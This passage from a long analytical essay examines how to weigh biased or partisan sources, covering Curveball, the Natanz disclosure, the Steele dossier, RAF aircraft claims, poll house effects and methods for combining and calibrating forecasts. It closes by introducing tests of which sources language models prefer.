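The estimate's claim about mobile biological weapons plants came mainly from Rafid Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He had told German intelligence that he worked on the programme. After the war the CIA suspected that he had lied to win permanent asylum. A relative of his had ties to the INC, and stories soon spread that Chalabi's people had coached him, but the Senate committee and the commission both found no evidence that the group was behind his claims. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had made the story up because he wanted to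 bring down Saddam. No exile group's name appeared on his reports to put an analyst on guard.

The Germans questioned him and refused to let the Americans do so. They passed summaries to the DIA's human intelligence branch, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Its officials did not check him, because they saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought that validating a source was the analysts' job. The analysts could not meet him, so they could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible. A competent chemical engineer could pass that test without ever having seen a mobile weapons plant. American contractors later confirmed that the design he described would work, and the CIA listed this among its reasons to believe him.

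There were plenty of warnings about the source. The one American official who had met him, in May 2000, reported that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that the weapons trailers supposedly took, but analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put it up temporarily to fool the satellites. Analysts who reason this way can't learn anything from a photograph, because they treat a clear road and a blocked one as equally good support for the source.

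The estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies "deemed credible". This apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it as a judgment of the man. The estimate also attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the mobile plants, while three other people had supplied one each, including Source Two and a source who took back his story in October 2003. The estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

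Some CIA operations officers tried to stop the agency from relying on Curveball. One division chief said that a German intelligence representative told him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, but that the German service would deny this if anyone asked publicly. In December another officer noted that Curveball had been more cooperative while he still needed help with resettlement. She argued in a heated meeting that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described, not that anyone made weapons there. The analyst in charge of the subject replied that Curveball's information was detailed, accurate and confirmed by another source, and prevailed. The division chief later said that, before Powell spoke, he had warned the CIA's deputy director in person and its director by telephone. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence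 Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that neither leader remembered being warned.

After the invasion, investigators found no mobile weapons programme. Curveball had lost his job at the office in question in 1995, the year he said the programme began. He claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was abroad at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reporting that May.

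Curveball's German handlers told the Los Angeles Times, in *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, that his information had often been vague, mostly second-hand and impossible to confirm. By then they had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him, and their service had agreed in December 2002 to let Washington use his claims in public. But the CIA's own station had warned in a January 2003 message that the Germans could not verify his reporting, so they did not invent this problem afterwards.

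### Natanz

The National Council of Resistance of Iran wanted to overthrow the Islamic Republic, and its main member, the People's Mojahedin (MEK), was then on the US list of terrorist organisations, so its motives were plain. Jafarzadeh (2002), in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, set out the group's claims at the Washington press conference. He said that one secret nuclear project, disguised as a desert reclamation scheme, was near the old Kashan–Natanz highway, and he gave the Tehran address of a front company called Kala-Electric. He said security was so tight that guards had turned away the province's deputy governor general. He placed the second project, for heavy water, on a river bank near Arak.

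These claims held up well. Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant and Arak was a heavy water site, and inspectors later established that Iran had tested centrifuges at the front company's premises in Tehran. But the published remarks never mention enrichment. Arms Control Wonk reports that the group described Natanz as a site for producing nuclear fuel, and that a Washington research institute first publicly identified it as a probable centrifuge plant that December, after studying satellite photographs. Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* later credited the group with announcing an underground enrichment facility, and Arms Control Wonk (2007) describes a press release in which the group claimed to have been the first to reveal Iran's enrichment. An analyst who compiles a source's record from later news stories may therefore credit it with things it did not say at the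 time.

The rest of the statement was weaker. Jafarzadeh said "with certainty" that Iran had the region's highest level of biological weapons production and storage, a claim nobody has publicly confirmed. He also said that Iran could carry out a nuclear test within several years, but two decades later it had not done so. An officer who gave the whole statement a single credibility rating would have underrated the addresses or overrated the biological weapons claim.

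The announcement set off one of the most intensive inspections in the history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), but it may have had almost no effect inside the American government. The journalist Mark Hibbs reported in December 2002 that US analysts had been investigating both sites for about a year and had given the IAEA their coordinates roughly six months earlier. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed that timing the same month. In 2004 CIA director George Tenet said it was "flat wrong" that US intelligence agencies had been surprised. He was defending his agency's reputation after Iraq, so his statement alone would be weak evidence, but Hibbs and ElBaradei had given their accounts before the invasion.

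It is still unclear where the group got its information. Jafarzadeh credited his organisation's network inside Iran. Arms Control Wonk argues that somebody leaked it, and the Christian Science Monitor reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence supplied it. If either is right, the success at Natanz is evidence of the supplier's access and says little about what the exiles could find out by themselves. If the leaked findings were American, analysts in the United States could also mistake the exiles' repetition of them for independent confirmation.

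Some of the group's later claims failed. In 2010 it said that tunnels west of Tehran hid an enrichment plant, but American officials replied that they had known about the tunnels for years and had no reason to think they were nuclear. In February 2015, during negotiations over a nuclear deal that it opposed, the group claimed that Tehran had another secret enrichment site, called Lavizan-3. Outside analysts traced its photograph of a blast-proof door to an Iranian safe company's website, and the alleged enrichment site appeared to belong to a firm that made identity documents. A ministry that had come to trust the group more because of Natanz would have been most at risk of being misled during those negotiations, when the group had most to gain from a false alarm.

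### The Steele dossier and the FBI

The dossier was a set of reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, on Trump's alleged ties to Russia. Stars and Stripes (2025) describes it as opposition research funded by Democrats. The Clinton campaign and the Democratic National Committee paid a research company, Fusion GPS, through a law firm, and Fusion GPS hired Steele. Much of his information came from one contact, who had gathered it from his own acquaintances.

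Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's Inspector General, examined the FBI's use of the dossier in a December 2019 report. In October 2016, the FBI had asked a secret court for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump adviser. In a footnote to the application, the FBI told the judge that whoever hired Steele was probably looking for material to discredit Trump's campaign. So the court had some idea of the motive but did not know that the Democrats were paying.

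The application's description of Steele's reliability was worse, stating that his earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". Horowitz found that this overstated his record and that the FBI agent who handled him had not approved the wording. Even a judge who sensibly discounted Steele's claims because of his client's politics would have been misled, because the overstatement gave her a reason to remove the discount.

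A Justice Department official later told the FBI that Steele was desperate to keep Trump from being elected. In January 2017 agents interviewed Steele's main contact, whose account raised serious doubts about how Steele had presented the information. The FBI told none of this to the judges who renewed the surveillance three times. Horowitz counted 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications. The FBI's checks of the dossier mostly confirmed dates, places and job titles, many of them already public. Agents could not corroborate much of the rest, and found that some of it was wrong.

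Horowitz also found that the dossier played a central part in the decision to seek surveillance, but no part in the FBI's decision to open its Russia investigation that July. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias drove either decision.

### The dossier and the assessment of Russian interference

President Obama ordered a review of Russian activity in December 2016, and the intelligence agencies published an unclassified version of their assessment the next month. They attributed three aims to Vladimir Putin: to undermine faith in American democracy, to damage Clinton, and to help Trump, whose victory he "aspired" to bring about, in the assessment's disputed wording. Whether these conclusions were sound is a separate question from whether the dossier was reliable, though people on both sides have often treated an answer about the dossier as an answer about the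 conclusions.

The Senate Intelligence Committee, under a Republican majority, published its bipartisan review in 2020. It judged the assessment coherent and well constructed. It accepted the agencies' different levels of confidence in the third aim as an honest disagreement, and reported that analysts had felt no political pressure to reach particular conclusions. It also found that the dossier had not been used to support the assessment's judgments.

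The last finding now looks too generous. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), which director John Ratcliffe ordered, reports that FBI leaders made their participation depend on the dossier's inclusion. The CIA's two senior managers for Russia objected that the dossier failed the most basic standards, and the agency's head of analysis warned that including it in any form would risk "the credibility of the entire paper". John Brennan, then the CIA's director, overruled them. The agencies' heads settled on a two-page summary in an annex, with a disclaimer that analysts had not used it to reach their conclusions. But in the main text, the fourth point supporting the "aspired" judgment also referred readers to the annex. Dunleavy (2025), in *Dems fight Gabbard's disclosure with faulty Senate report*, is right that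 this is hard to reconcile with what the senators said.

The judgment did not necessarily come from the dossier. According to the CIA's chronology, the draft that analysts discussed on 19 December already contained the "aspired" judgment, and its writers first learned of the dossier the next day. Unless someone had passed them the dossier's contents earlier without saying so, they reached the judgment without it.

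That judgment had other weaknesses. It relied heavily on one secret CIA report, which included a clause that a senior officer said "five people read" in five ways. The assessment left out some credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in the judgment, but the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence, which the reviewers thought fitted the evidence better. They raised no such objection to the judgments about the other two aims, which several good sources supported, and they called the overall assessment "defensible".

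House Republicans were harsher. Majority staff on the House Intelligence Committee began their report in 2017 and finished it in 2020. CBS News reports that Kash Patel, later Trump's FBI director, was then a lead staffer. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released the committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment* (2025) that July. According to Pentchoukov (2025), the staff found most of the assessment's judgments sound but said that the one about Putin's preference broke six analytic standards, including the requirement to describe the quality of sources properly. The Washington Examiner (2025) reports that they found the only classified basis for saying Putin "aspired" to help Trump win was one vague, unverifiable line in a substandard report.

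The two critical reviews disagree about that line. The CIA's reviewers did not dispute the report's quality. They went back to the raw intelligence and found that the assessment used the reading that fitted it best. Their check deserves some weight, especially because it favoured people their director was criticising, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

Gabbard went much further than either review. ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025) accuses the Obama administration of manufacturing the assessment. That accusation is hard to reconcile with a House report that found most of the assessment sound.

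Among the critics of the releases, DiResta (2025), in *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, accuses Ratcliffe of encouraging a rewriting of history with a review that concentrated on one sentence. *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence* (Tompkins, 2025) reports that the assessment's principal author, now retired, denied any interference from above and called the CIA review "100 percent a political move". emptywheel's *Think of the HPSCI Report as a Time Machine* (2025) points to evidence that later investigations uncovered. Such evidence can show that the agencies were right about Putin, but it cannot justify high confidence in December 2016, before the agencies had that evidence.

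All these people have an interest in how the dispute is settled, and the stakes have grown. In September 2026 a Florida grand jury subpoenaed Brennan, according to ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026). His lawyers said they expected charges in two investigations, Deese (2026) reported in *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases*. Statements against interest are the most useful evidence in a dispute like this. Ratcliffe's own agency called the assessment defensible, House Republicans accepted most of its judgments, and a Republican-led Senate committee endorsed it while Trump was president. On the critics' side, the CIA's Russia managers objected to the dossier at the time, even though their own director wanted it included. Together, these statements suggest that the assessment was mostly sound but had one overconfident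 judgment and an annex that should have been left out.

### What other rules would have changed

A flat discount for partisanship would have done little in the Curveball case, because he came to the Americans as a German service's informant, not as a partisan. It would have reduced the influence of the INC's Source Two, but also of the INC reports that helped protect Iraqi hospitals. It would have weakened the FBI's case for monitoring Page, which would have been an improvement. The CIA's Russia specialists had already given the dossier no weight, but their director overruled them, so a rule for analysts would not have kept it out of the assessment.

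Demanding corroboration works best when a claim is easy to check. Anyone who knew the location of Natanz could order a satellite photograph of it, so the IAEA did not need to decide how far it trusted the exiles. The dossier would not have met a demand for corroboration, because most of what the FBI could confirm in it was not important. The agencies believed they already had corroboration for Curveball's claims, so demanding it would have helped only if someone had insisted on independent evidence of the weapons work itself and noticed that one of the supporting witnesses was a known fabricator.

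Better descriptions of the sources might have helped most in the Iraq cases, and would have taken little effort. The estimate could have included this one: "No American has been allowed to debrief the main source. He supplied about 97 per cent of the reports on this subject, and two foreign services have doubts about him." A warning attached to Source Two's report would have kept that report out of Powell's speech if anyone had read the warning. In the FBI's applications, an accurate account of Steele's record and of what his main contact said in January 2017 would have given the judges grounds to refuse at least the renewals.

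Even so, a better description of Curveball might not have changed the analysts' minds about Iraq. The CIA's weapons analysts knew about most of his problems and still believed him. They had underestimated Iraq's weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to do so again, and a source who confirms a strong expectation looks reliable for that reason alone. The commission blamed the prevailing assumption that Iraq had weapons, more than the management failures, for the mistaken judgment about biological weapons. Fuller descriptions would have given policymakers a chance to disagree with the analysts, though some policymakers were already set on war.

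### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Three of these four cases involve serious failures, but they are not a representative sample of partisan claims. Governments investigate disasters and seldom hold inquiries into claims that proved accurate, such as an exile's correct address for a barracks.

Suppose exiles make 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true and 100 are false, and that one in 10 false claims becomes famous, because it helps to start a war or a scandal, but only one in 300 true claims does. Ten false claims and three true ones would then become famous. Someone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that 77 per cent of exiles' claims are false, when the real figure is 10 per cent. The error can also run the other way, because false claims that nobody checks will not appear in any inquiry.

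Warning signs are also hard to judge in hindsight. Curveball's hangover looks damning now, but some informants with hangovers tell the truth, and no commission has counted how many. To learn whether erratic behaviour predicts lying, an agency would have to compare the behaviour of all its informants, including those whose reports proved correct.

The INC's list of defectors is the closest thing to a fair sample in these records, because the Senate committee also examined the unremarkable ones. Orton counts nineteen sources in and around the group. The agencies judged at least two to be fabricators and confirmed much of what some of the others said. Many of the rest gave information that seemed plausible but nobody fully verified, so even this list cannot show how often the group was right.

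## Track records: correcting biased numbers once the truth is known

Wars and elections produce many partisan numbers that can be checked later. Historians can compare an air force's claims of enemy aircraft shot down with the enemy's own loss records, and anyone can compare a campaign's published poll with the vote count. With enough of these comparisons, an analyst can see how large a bias is and whether it is stable enough to correct for.

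### Aircraft claimed in the Battle of Britain

On 15 September 1940 the Royal Air Force (RAF) claimed to have shot down 185 German aircraft. German records show about 60 lost, so the claim was 3.1 times the true figure. The Battle of Britain ran from 10 July to 31 October by the traditional dating, which the RAF Museum's *15 Sept Podcast* follows. For that period, Winston Churchill's *Their Finest Hour* (1949) lists 2,698 British claims and 1,733 losses in German records, a ratio of 1.6. Some historians count fewer German losses, which puts the ratio closer to 2.

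The RAF had tried hard to get the number right. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who commanded its fighters, explained the procedure in a despatch that The London Gazette (1946) printed. Intelligence officers questioned each pilot separately after combat, and the totals included only the victories they classed as certain. Dowding knew that pilots overstated, and that two of them sometimes fired at the same aircraft without noticing each other. He thought the damaged German aircraft that never got home roughly offset these errors, and judged his figures "perhaps not far out", but they were more than 50 per cent too high. Separate questioning can expose a pilot who exaggerates, but it can't show that two honest pilots have claimed the same aircraft. Double counting probably gets worse when many fighters attack the same formation, which may be why the ratio was so high on 15 September.

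The same air force counted its own losses much more accurately. *Losses in Men* (1940), a report that week in New Zealand's Evening Post, lists 25 British aircraft lost on the 15th alongside the 185 German ones. Later counts put the British losses at a little under 30.

Commanders in the Second World War often divided claims by two. The table shows how that would have worked.

| Who claimed, and when | Claimed | Lost, in the other side's records | Ratio | Half the claim |
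|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF, 18 August 1940 | 144 | 69 | 2.1 | 72 |
| Luftwaffe, 18 August 1940 | 147 | 68 | 2.2 | 74 |
| RAF, 15 September 1940 | 185 | 60 | 3.1 | 93 |
| RAF, whole battle | 2,698 | 1,733 | 1.6 | 1,349 |
| RAF fighters over northern Europe, June to December 1941 | 711 | about 103 (the two main opposing units) | 6.9 | 356 |

Halving the claims works well for both sides on 18 August and badly everywhere else. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to learn a correction from a track record. The RAF's motives had hardly changed between 1940 and 1941, but its pilots were now fighting over enemy territory, where the British could not look for wrecks. An analyst who applied the 1940 ratio of 1.6 to the 1941 claims would have estimated 456 German losses, more than four times the true number.

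Dowding also used a check that needs no track record. In August 1940 the Secretary of State for Air worried how Americans would view the gap between British and German claims. Dowding replied that if the German figures were right, the Germans would be in London in a week. Adding up a source's claims and working out what would follow if they were true can expose an exaggeration quickly. In four days at Kursk in July 1943, Soviet forces claimed to have shot down 878 German aircraft, more than the Germans had in the air there, while German records show 97 losses.

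### How poll aggregators measure a lean

Election polls offer a much longer record. Aggregators, which average other people's polls, have found that some firms persistently report higher support for one party than other firms do, a difference they call a house effect. It need not reflect anyone's politics, and a partisan broadcaster can run a neutral poll.

Silver Bulletin, the statistician Nate Silver's site, estimates house effects by averaging the polls of a race and measuring how far each firm's polls are from that average. It moves the firm's polls part of the way toward the average, recalculates, and repeats the process until the numbers settle. Highly rated firms have more influence on the average used to measure house effects, and polls with partisan sponsors have none when the question is which party people want in Congress. The site also limits each firm's total weight, so a pollster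 can't dominate the average by publishing every day.

The more polls a measured lean comes from, the more of it should be removed. FiftyPlusOne, which collects polls and forecasts US congressional elections, subtracts a fraction n/(n + 5) of the lean for a firm with n polls. If a firm's polls run 3 points towards the Democrats, FiftyPlusOne moves them back by 0.9 points after two polls, 1.5 after five and 2.7 after fifty. This applies the shrinkage from the theory section to the bias itself. A firm's record from earlier elections makes up at most about a fifth of the estimate of its lean in House races and a tenth in Senate races.

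In September 2024, Silver Bulletin's *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?* gave Rasmussen Reports a house effect of 2.6 points towards the Republicans. A Rasmussen poll with Donald Trump one point ahead therefore counted as roughly a two-point lead for Kamala Harris. Trump won by about 1.5 points, so the raw figure would have been closer to the result. One example doesn't discredit the method, which aims to estimate what an average pollster would have found. But if the average pollster is wrong, the correction can make a partisan pollster's number less accurate.

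### Polls that campaigns pay for

When a campaign or party group pays for a poll, aggregators assume a lean before seeing any track record, but their estimates of its size vary a lot. FiftyPlusOne finds that since 1998 such polls of House and Senate races have overstated support for their side by about 2 points. It shifts the polls back and gives them about half the usual weight. Silver Bulletin starts by assuming a lean of 1.7 points in the margin between the parties for polls of the national House vote, and says that partisan presidential polls typically exaggerate their candidate's margin by about 3 points. *Midterm maths*, an account of another averaging model, puts the exaggeration of the margin at 6.6 points.

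Part of the disagreement comes from units, since moving 2 points from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 4. The models also cover different races and control for different things. Still, an analyst who wanted one number for how much partisans exaggerate would find estimates that differ almost fourfold, even though official election results come out every two years.

A campaign can produce a bias of this size without falsifying any interviews. Suppose it runs five honest polls and publishes only the one most favorable to its candidate. If the random error in each poll's margin has a standard deviation of about 4 points, the published poll will overstate the candidate's margin by 4.7 points on average.

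Campaigns don't always want to look as strong as possible. Some now prefer to show a close race, and *Why does every poll seem to show a tossup now?* (Wyhof-Rudnick, 2026) traces this to 2018, when The New York Times and Siena College published polls of dozens of House races. Donations rose most where the Democrat was narrowly behind, and campaigns began to release more polls that showed close races. By mid-September 2026, 77 per cent of the polls released by Democratic campaigns and their allies showed a race within five points, the highest share on record. Some of those races really were close, because it was a good year for Democrats. But a candidate who is 15 points behind and wants donations has to exaggerate far more than one who is 3 points behind, so no constant offset will correct both polls.

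Ignoring these polls would have left little information about many districts. National Journal's *Flood of internal polls cloud race for the House* (2026) describes Democratic polls as some of the only evidence about districts that had just become competitive.

The published rules can be tried on a real case. In October 2026 Jonny Larsen, the Democratic candidate in Utah's 4th district, released a poll he had conducted himself. Radcliffe (2026), in *Campaigns need to hire real pollsters from here on out*, reports that it had him more than 20 points ahead. The only independent poll, for the Utah Debate Commission, had him 9 points behind. A simplified version of FiftyPlusOne's correction goes like this:

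1. Start with a lead of 20.
2. Correct for the sponsor. Moving 2 points from Larsen to his opponent cuts the lead to 16.
3. Correct for the pollster. The adjusted figure is still 25 points above the independent poll. With a single poll, n/(n + 5) keeps a sixth of that lean, about 4 points, which leaves a lead of 12.
4. Average it with the independent poll, at half weight: (0.5 × 12 − 9) / 1.5 = −2.

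Larsen ends up 2 points behind in a district that Trump had won by more than 30 points. The arithmetic is fine, but it assumes that Larsen's survey has the usual lean of a campaign poll. A 20-point lead there is so far outside the usual range of error that a faulty survey is a much better explanation, so the poll should get almost no weight. Radcliffe called the result highly improbable, and FiftyPlusOne tightened its screening of pollsters.

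Fabricated data is even worse. PBS News' *A company says its polls were fake. Here's what happened* (2026) describes a national polling organisation that admitted in October to fabricating most of its data as an experiment to expose weaknesses in the industry. Shifting its figures by two points to correct for bias would only have made them look more credible.

Analysts can also mistake an error that all polls share for partisan bias. If a campaign poll misses by ten points and other polls miss by as much, the miss is little evidence of bias by the campaign. Scher (2026), in *Internal Polls Flopped in Michigan and Hawaii*, found that campaign polls overstated progressive candidates in two Democratic primaries that summer. But in the Michigan Senate race, public opinion polls also gave Abdul El-Sayed double-digit leads, according to PBS News' *Why primary polls appear to be so inaccurate this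 year* (2026), and he won by one point.

### Error that all the polls share

House effects compare pollsters with one another, so they can't reveal an error that all pollsters share. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, measured that error by comparing 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 state-level American elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share of the vote was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the pollsters' stated margins of error implied. The error shared by all polls of the same race averaged about 2 points, sometimes towards one party and sometimes towards the other. This shifts the gap between two candidates by about 4 points, and averaging more polls doesn't reduce it.

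*The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats beat their final polling averages in the 2026 midterms by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) ranks five pollsters in the closest Senate races by the average size of their errors, with AtlasIntel second and YouGov third. Including the direction of the errors changes how the pollsters compare. In the table, a minus sign means that the poll understated the Democrat, who won in every state.

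| State | Democrat's winning margin | AtlasIntel's error | YouGov's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 4.2 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Kansas | 5.4 | +1.6 | −4.4 |
| Maine | 6.2 | +2.9 | −1.2 |
| Ohio | 5.0 | +2.5 | −3.0 |
| Texas | 12.1 | −6.2 | −8.1 |
| Average error | | +0.1 | −4.0 |
| Average size of error | | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Average size after removing the average error | | 2.6 | 1.8 |

In these five states, AtlasIntel's errors were almost all noise, while YouGov's were mostly bias. Correcting for YouGov's average error would have made it the more accurate of the two, but nobody knew that error in advance, and five races is a small sample. Stevenson's ranking can't be used to learn an offset either, because it omits the direction of the errors, as the Admiralty grades do.

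Correcting for a known house effect would have helped much less. InsiderAdvantage's October poll in Iowa had the Republican, Ashley Hinson, ahead by 1.5 points, and she lost by 4.2. Silver Bulletin's 2024 estimate of the firm's house effect was 0.8 points towards the Republicans. Subtracting that still leaves Hinson ahead by 0.7 and reduces the error only from 5.7 points to 4.9. YouGov, also polling Iowa, was 3.2 points off in the same direction, so over half of InsiderAdvantage's error was probably not specific to the firm.

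Correcting the 2026 national House polls for the shared error in past polls would have made them less accurate. Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026) quotes Washington Post figures in which polls overstated Democrats by 3 points in 2016, 4.7 in 2020 and 2.9 in 2024, but were off by less than a point in the 2018 and 2022 midterms. The three large misses average 3.5 points. The final polling average in 2026 had Democrats ahead by 8.9 points, according to Rothschild's *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (2026), so a reader who subtracted 3.5 would have expected a lead of 5.4. Democrats were on course to win by about 14 when Morris wrote, so the correction would have increased the error from 5 points to nearly 9.

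Rothschild asks whether pollsters' earlier corrections caused the new miss. After 2016, many began to adjust their samples so that the share of people who recalled voting for Trump matched his actual share. Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting, in *Total Recall Bias*, pointed out before the election that some disappointed Trump voters no longer admitted to having voted for him. A representative sample would then appear to have too few Trump voters, and the adjustment would add too many. They estimated that this would understate Democratic support by 1 or 2 points. Morris mostly blames the models pollsters use to predict who will vote, especially those that relied on people's past voting. His own poll used the recalled-vote adjustment, and respondents who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15 points, close to the result. That is decent evidence that the adjustment needn't ruin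 a poll, though it can't rule out harm to other firms' samples. In both explanations, pollsters relied on a past election to describe voters who had since changed.

Sometimes a source's numbers are too biased to use but still rank cases well. Silver Bulletin found that the experts who rate congressional races tend to assume a politically neutral year until late in the campaign. In early August 2026, their ratings implied a national Democratic lead of about 2 points, while Silver's model estimated about 7. The model keeps the experts' ranking of the races and discards the national lead they imply. An analyst could do the same with exiles who inflate every workforce figure but may still know which of five sites is the largest.

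### Combining several records

Once an analyst has removed what bias she can from two sources, she has to decide how much weight each deserves. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, gave the answer for two unbiased forecasts. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their errors and ρ is the correlation between those errors, the best weight for the first is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

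and the second gets the rest. Suppose the second source's errors are twice as large as the first's. If they are independent, the better source gets 80 per cent of the weight. If they have a correlation of 0.5, it gets all of it, and the worse source adds nothing despite being informative by itself.

Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved Methods of Combining Forecasts*, handled the bias in the same step. They ran a regression of past outcomes on the past forecasts:

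outcome = a + b₁ × first forecast + b₂ × second forecast + error

The intercept *a* corrects for any constant bias. The exiles add 60 engineers and the government hides 20, so if their weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the weighted sum is 12 too high on average and the regression sets *a* at −12. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so the regression can also shrink the figures of a source that exaggerates by a percentage.

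All this requires a track record long enough to estimate the numbers from, and the gain from perfect weights is usually small. Suppose two independent sources have errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4. The best weights, 0.64 and 0.36, give a combined standard deviation of 2.4, while equal weights give 2.5. If the analyst has to estimate the weights from ten past forecasts by each source, her weight for the better source will fall between 0.37 and 0.84 nine times in ten. At those two ends, the combined standard deviation is 2.8 and 2.6 respectively, both worse than with equal weights. Smith and Wallis (2009) offered essentially this explanation for the repeated finding that simple averages beat weighted ones.

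Decision Desk HQ, an election-data company, goes further and does not adjust for house effects at all, saying that simplicity has worked well. That may be reasonable when there are many polls that lean in different directions, but it would be a bad policy for someone whose only two sources are exile groups with the same lean.

### Forecasts by intelligence analysts

Intelligence services can also track the accuracy of their own conclusions. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were very good at telling events that would occur from those that wouldn't. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder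 forecasts and on the ones that mattered most to policy.

Readers can correct a unit's forecasts by recalibrating them. If the events that the unit puts at 75 per cent happen 90 per cent of the time, a reader can treat its next 75 as a 90. Mandel and Barnes found that this sort of correction substantially reduced the underconfidence. Analysts needn't change how they work, but they do need to put numbers on their forecasts, and someone needs to record the outcomes.

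When several people forecast the same event, their average tends to be too cautious even if each of them is well calibrated. Suppose five analysts start from even odds, and each has a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70 per cent. The average is 70. But somebody who held all five pieces could multiply the likelihood ratios, (7/3)⁵, and would reach nearly 99 per cent. Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) give this as one of two reasons for extremizing, which means pushing a pooled probability towards 0 or 1. The other is that probabilities have limits. Random error in a forecast that should be 95 per cent has far more room to pull it down than up, so the average drifts towards the middle. A common formula raises the pooled odds to a power *a*:

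odds after extremizing = (pooled odds)ᵃ

With *a* = 2, a pooled 70 per cent becomes 84. With *a* = 5 it becomes 99, which is the correct figure for the five analysts because their evidence was separate. If all five had read the same report, the right value of *a* would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 70. Extremizing therefore assumes that people know different things. Several of the judgments about Iraq's mobile weapons plants came from analysts who had all read Curveball's reports, so extremizing those judgments would have made a bad estimate worse.

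Satopää and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, studied why some forecasters do better than others. Their BIN model assumes that all the relevant signals add up to a hidden quantity, and that the event happens if this quantity is above zero. Each forecaster has her own impression of the quantity. Bias is how far her impressions are shifted on average, information is how much of their variation follows the hidden quantity, and noise is the variation unrelated to it. They fitted the model to a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence, in which some volunteers got training, some worked in teams, and the best performers worked together. Training, teamwork and grouping the best performers all improved accuracy. Less noise was the most consistent reason, often accounting for about half of the gain.

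So an agency that corrected only its analysts' bias would leave much avoidable error in place. But the volunteers had no stake in the answers, and there is no reason to expect the same proportions among exiles or campaigns, where bias should account for more of the error.

### What carries over to secret reporting

The number of checked claims an analyst needs before correcting a source's figures depends on how large the source's bias is relative to its noise. Suppose the source has a constant bias *b* and noise with a standard deviation σ. If she uses its figures uncorrected, her expected squared error is *b*² + σ². If she subtracts the average error from *n* past cases, she removes the bias but adds the error in her estimate of it, so the total is σ² + σ²/*n*. Correcting is therefore better when *b* is larger than σ/√*n*. For example, if an exile group's workforce figures have a standard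 deviation of 40 percentage points around their usual exaggeration, an offset based on four checked sites helps only if the real exaggeration is above 20 percentage points, and an offset based on one site helps only if it is above 40. Shrinking the offset, as the aggregators do, makes a short record safer to use but doesn't add any information to it.

Analysts would be lucky to check even four figures from many secret sources. Pollsters get hundreds of results on one night, and historians could correct the RAF's claims only because the Allies won and captured the German files. Dowding could question his own pilots and inspect wrecks, but he still thought his totals were about right. The claims that do get checked are also an unrepresentative sample. Inspectors go to the sites that look most suspicious or that a government lets them enter, and a source's accuracy there may be a poor guide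 to its accuracy elsewhere.

As the theory section explained, a source that knows the size of a correction can cancel it. Aggregators publish their formulas, so any campaign can look the size up. A ministry can keep its correction secret, but the exiles can work it out if they notice that their figures always reappear a third lower in the minister's speeches. An election also exposes a campaign's bias, while the exiles' figures might go twenty years without a similar test.

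I expect correction to work best on routine, repeated numbers that somebody eventually checks, such as how many tanks a militia says it destroyed in places that satellites can photograph.

An analyst can log each such figure with its date, the circumstances in which the source made it and, once the truth is known, its signed error. She can keep separate offsets for claims made over friendly and hostile ground. With a single accusation about a hidden site, there is nothing to average, so she has to estimate how often the group accuses the innocent. The only test available the same evening may be the totals check that Dowding used, which here means asking whether a factory with 2,000 weapons workers would need more housing, buses and electricity than the town around it has.

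## Tests of which sources language models prefer

An analyst who logs a source's errors can use the log to explain why she discounts it. Language models also favour some sources over others, but usually without such a record. An inherited source preference is a model's tendency to favour some sources because of its training data, not because it has checked their accuracy. To look for these preferences, researchers change only the name attached to a text and see whether the model's choice or rating changes. For example, they might show a model the same paragraph about the tractor factory under the exile group's name and under a news agency's. They also repeat each comparison in the opposite order, since models can favour a text because of where it appears.

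### Outlets, journals and shops

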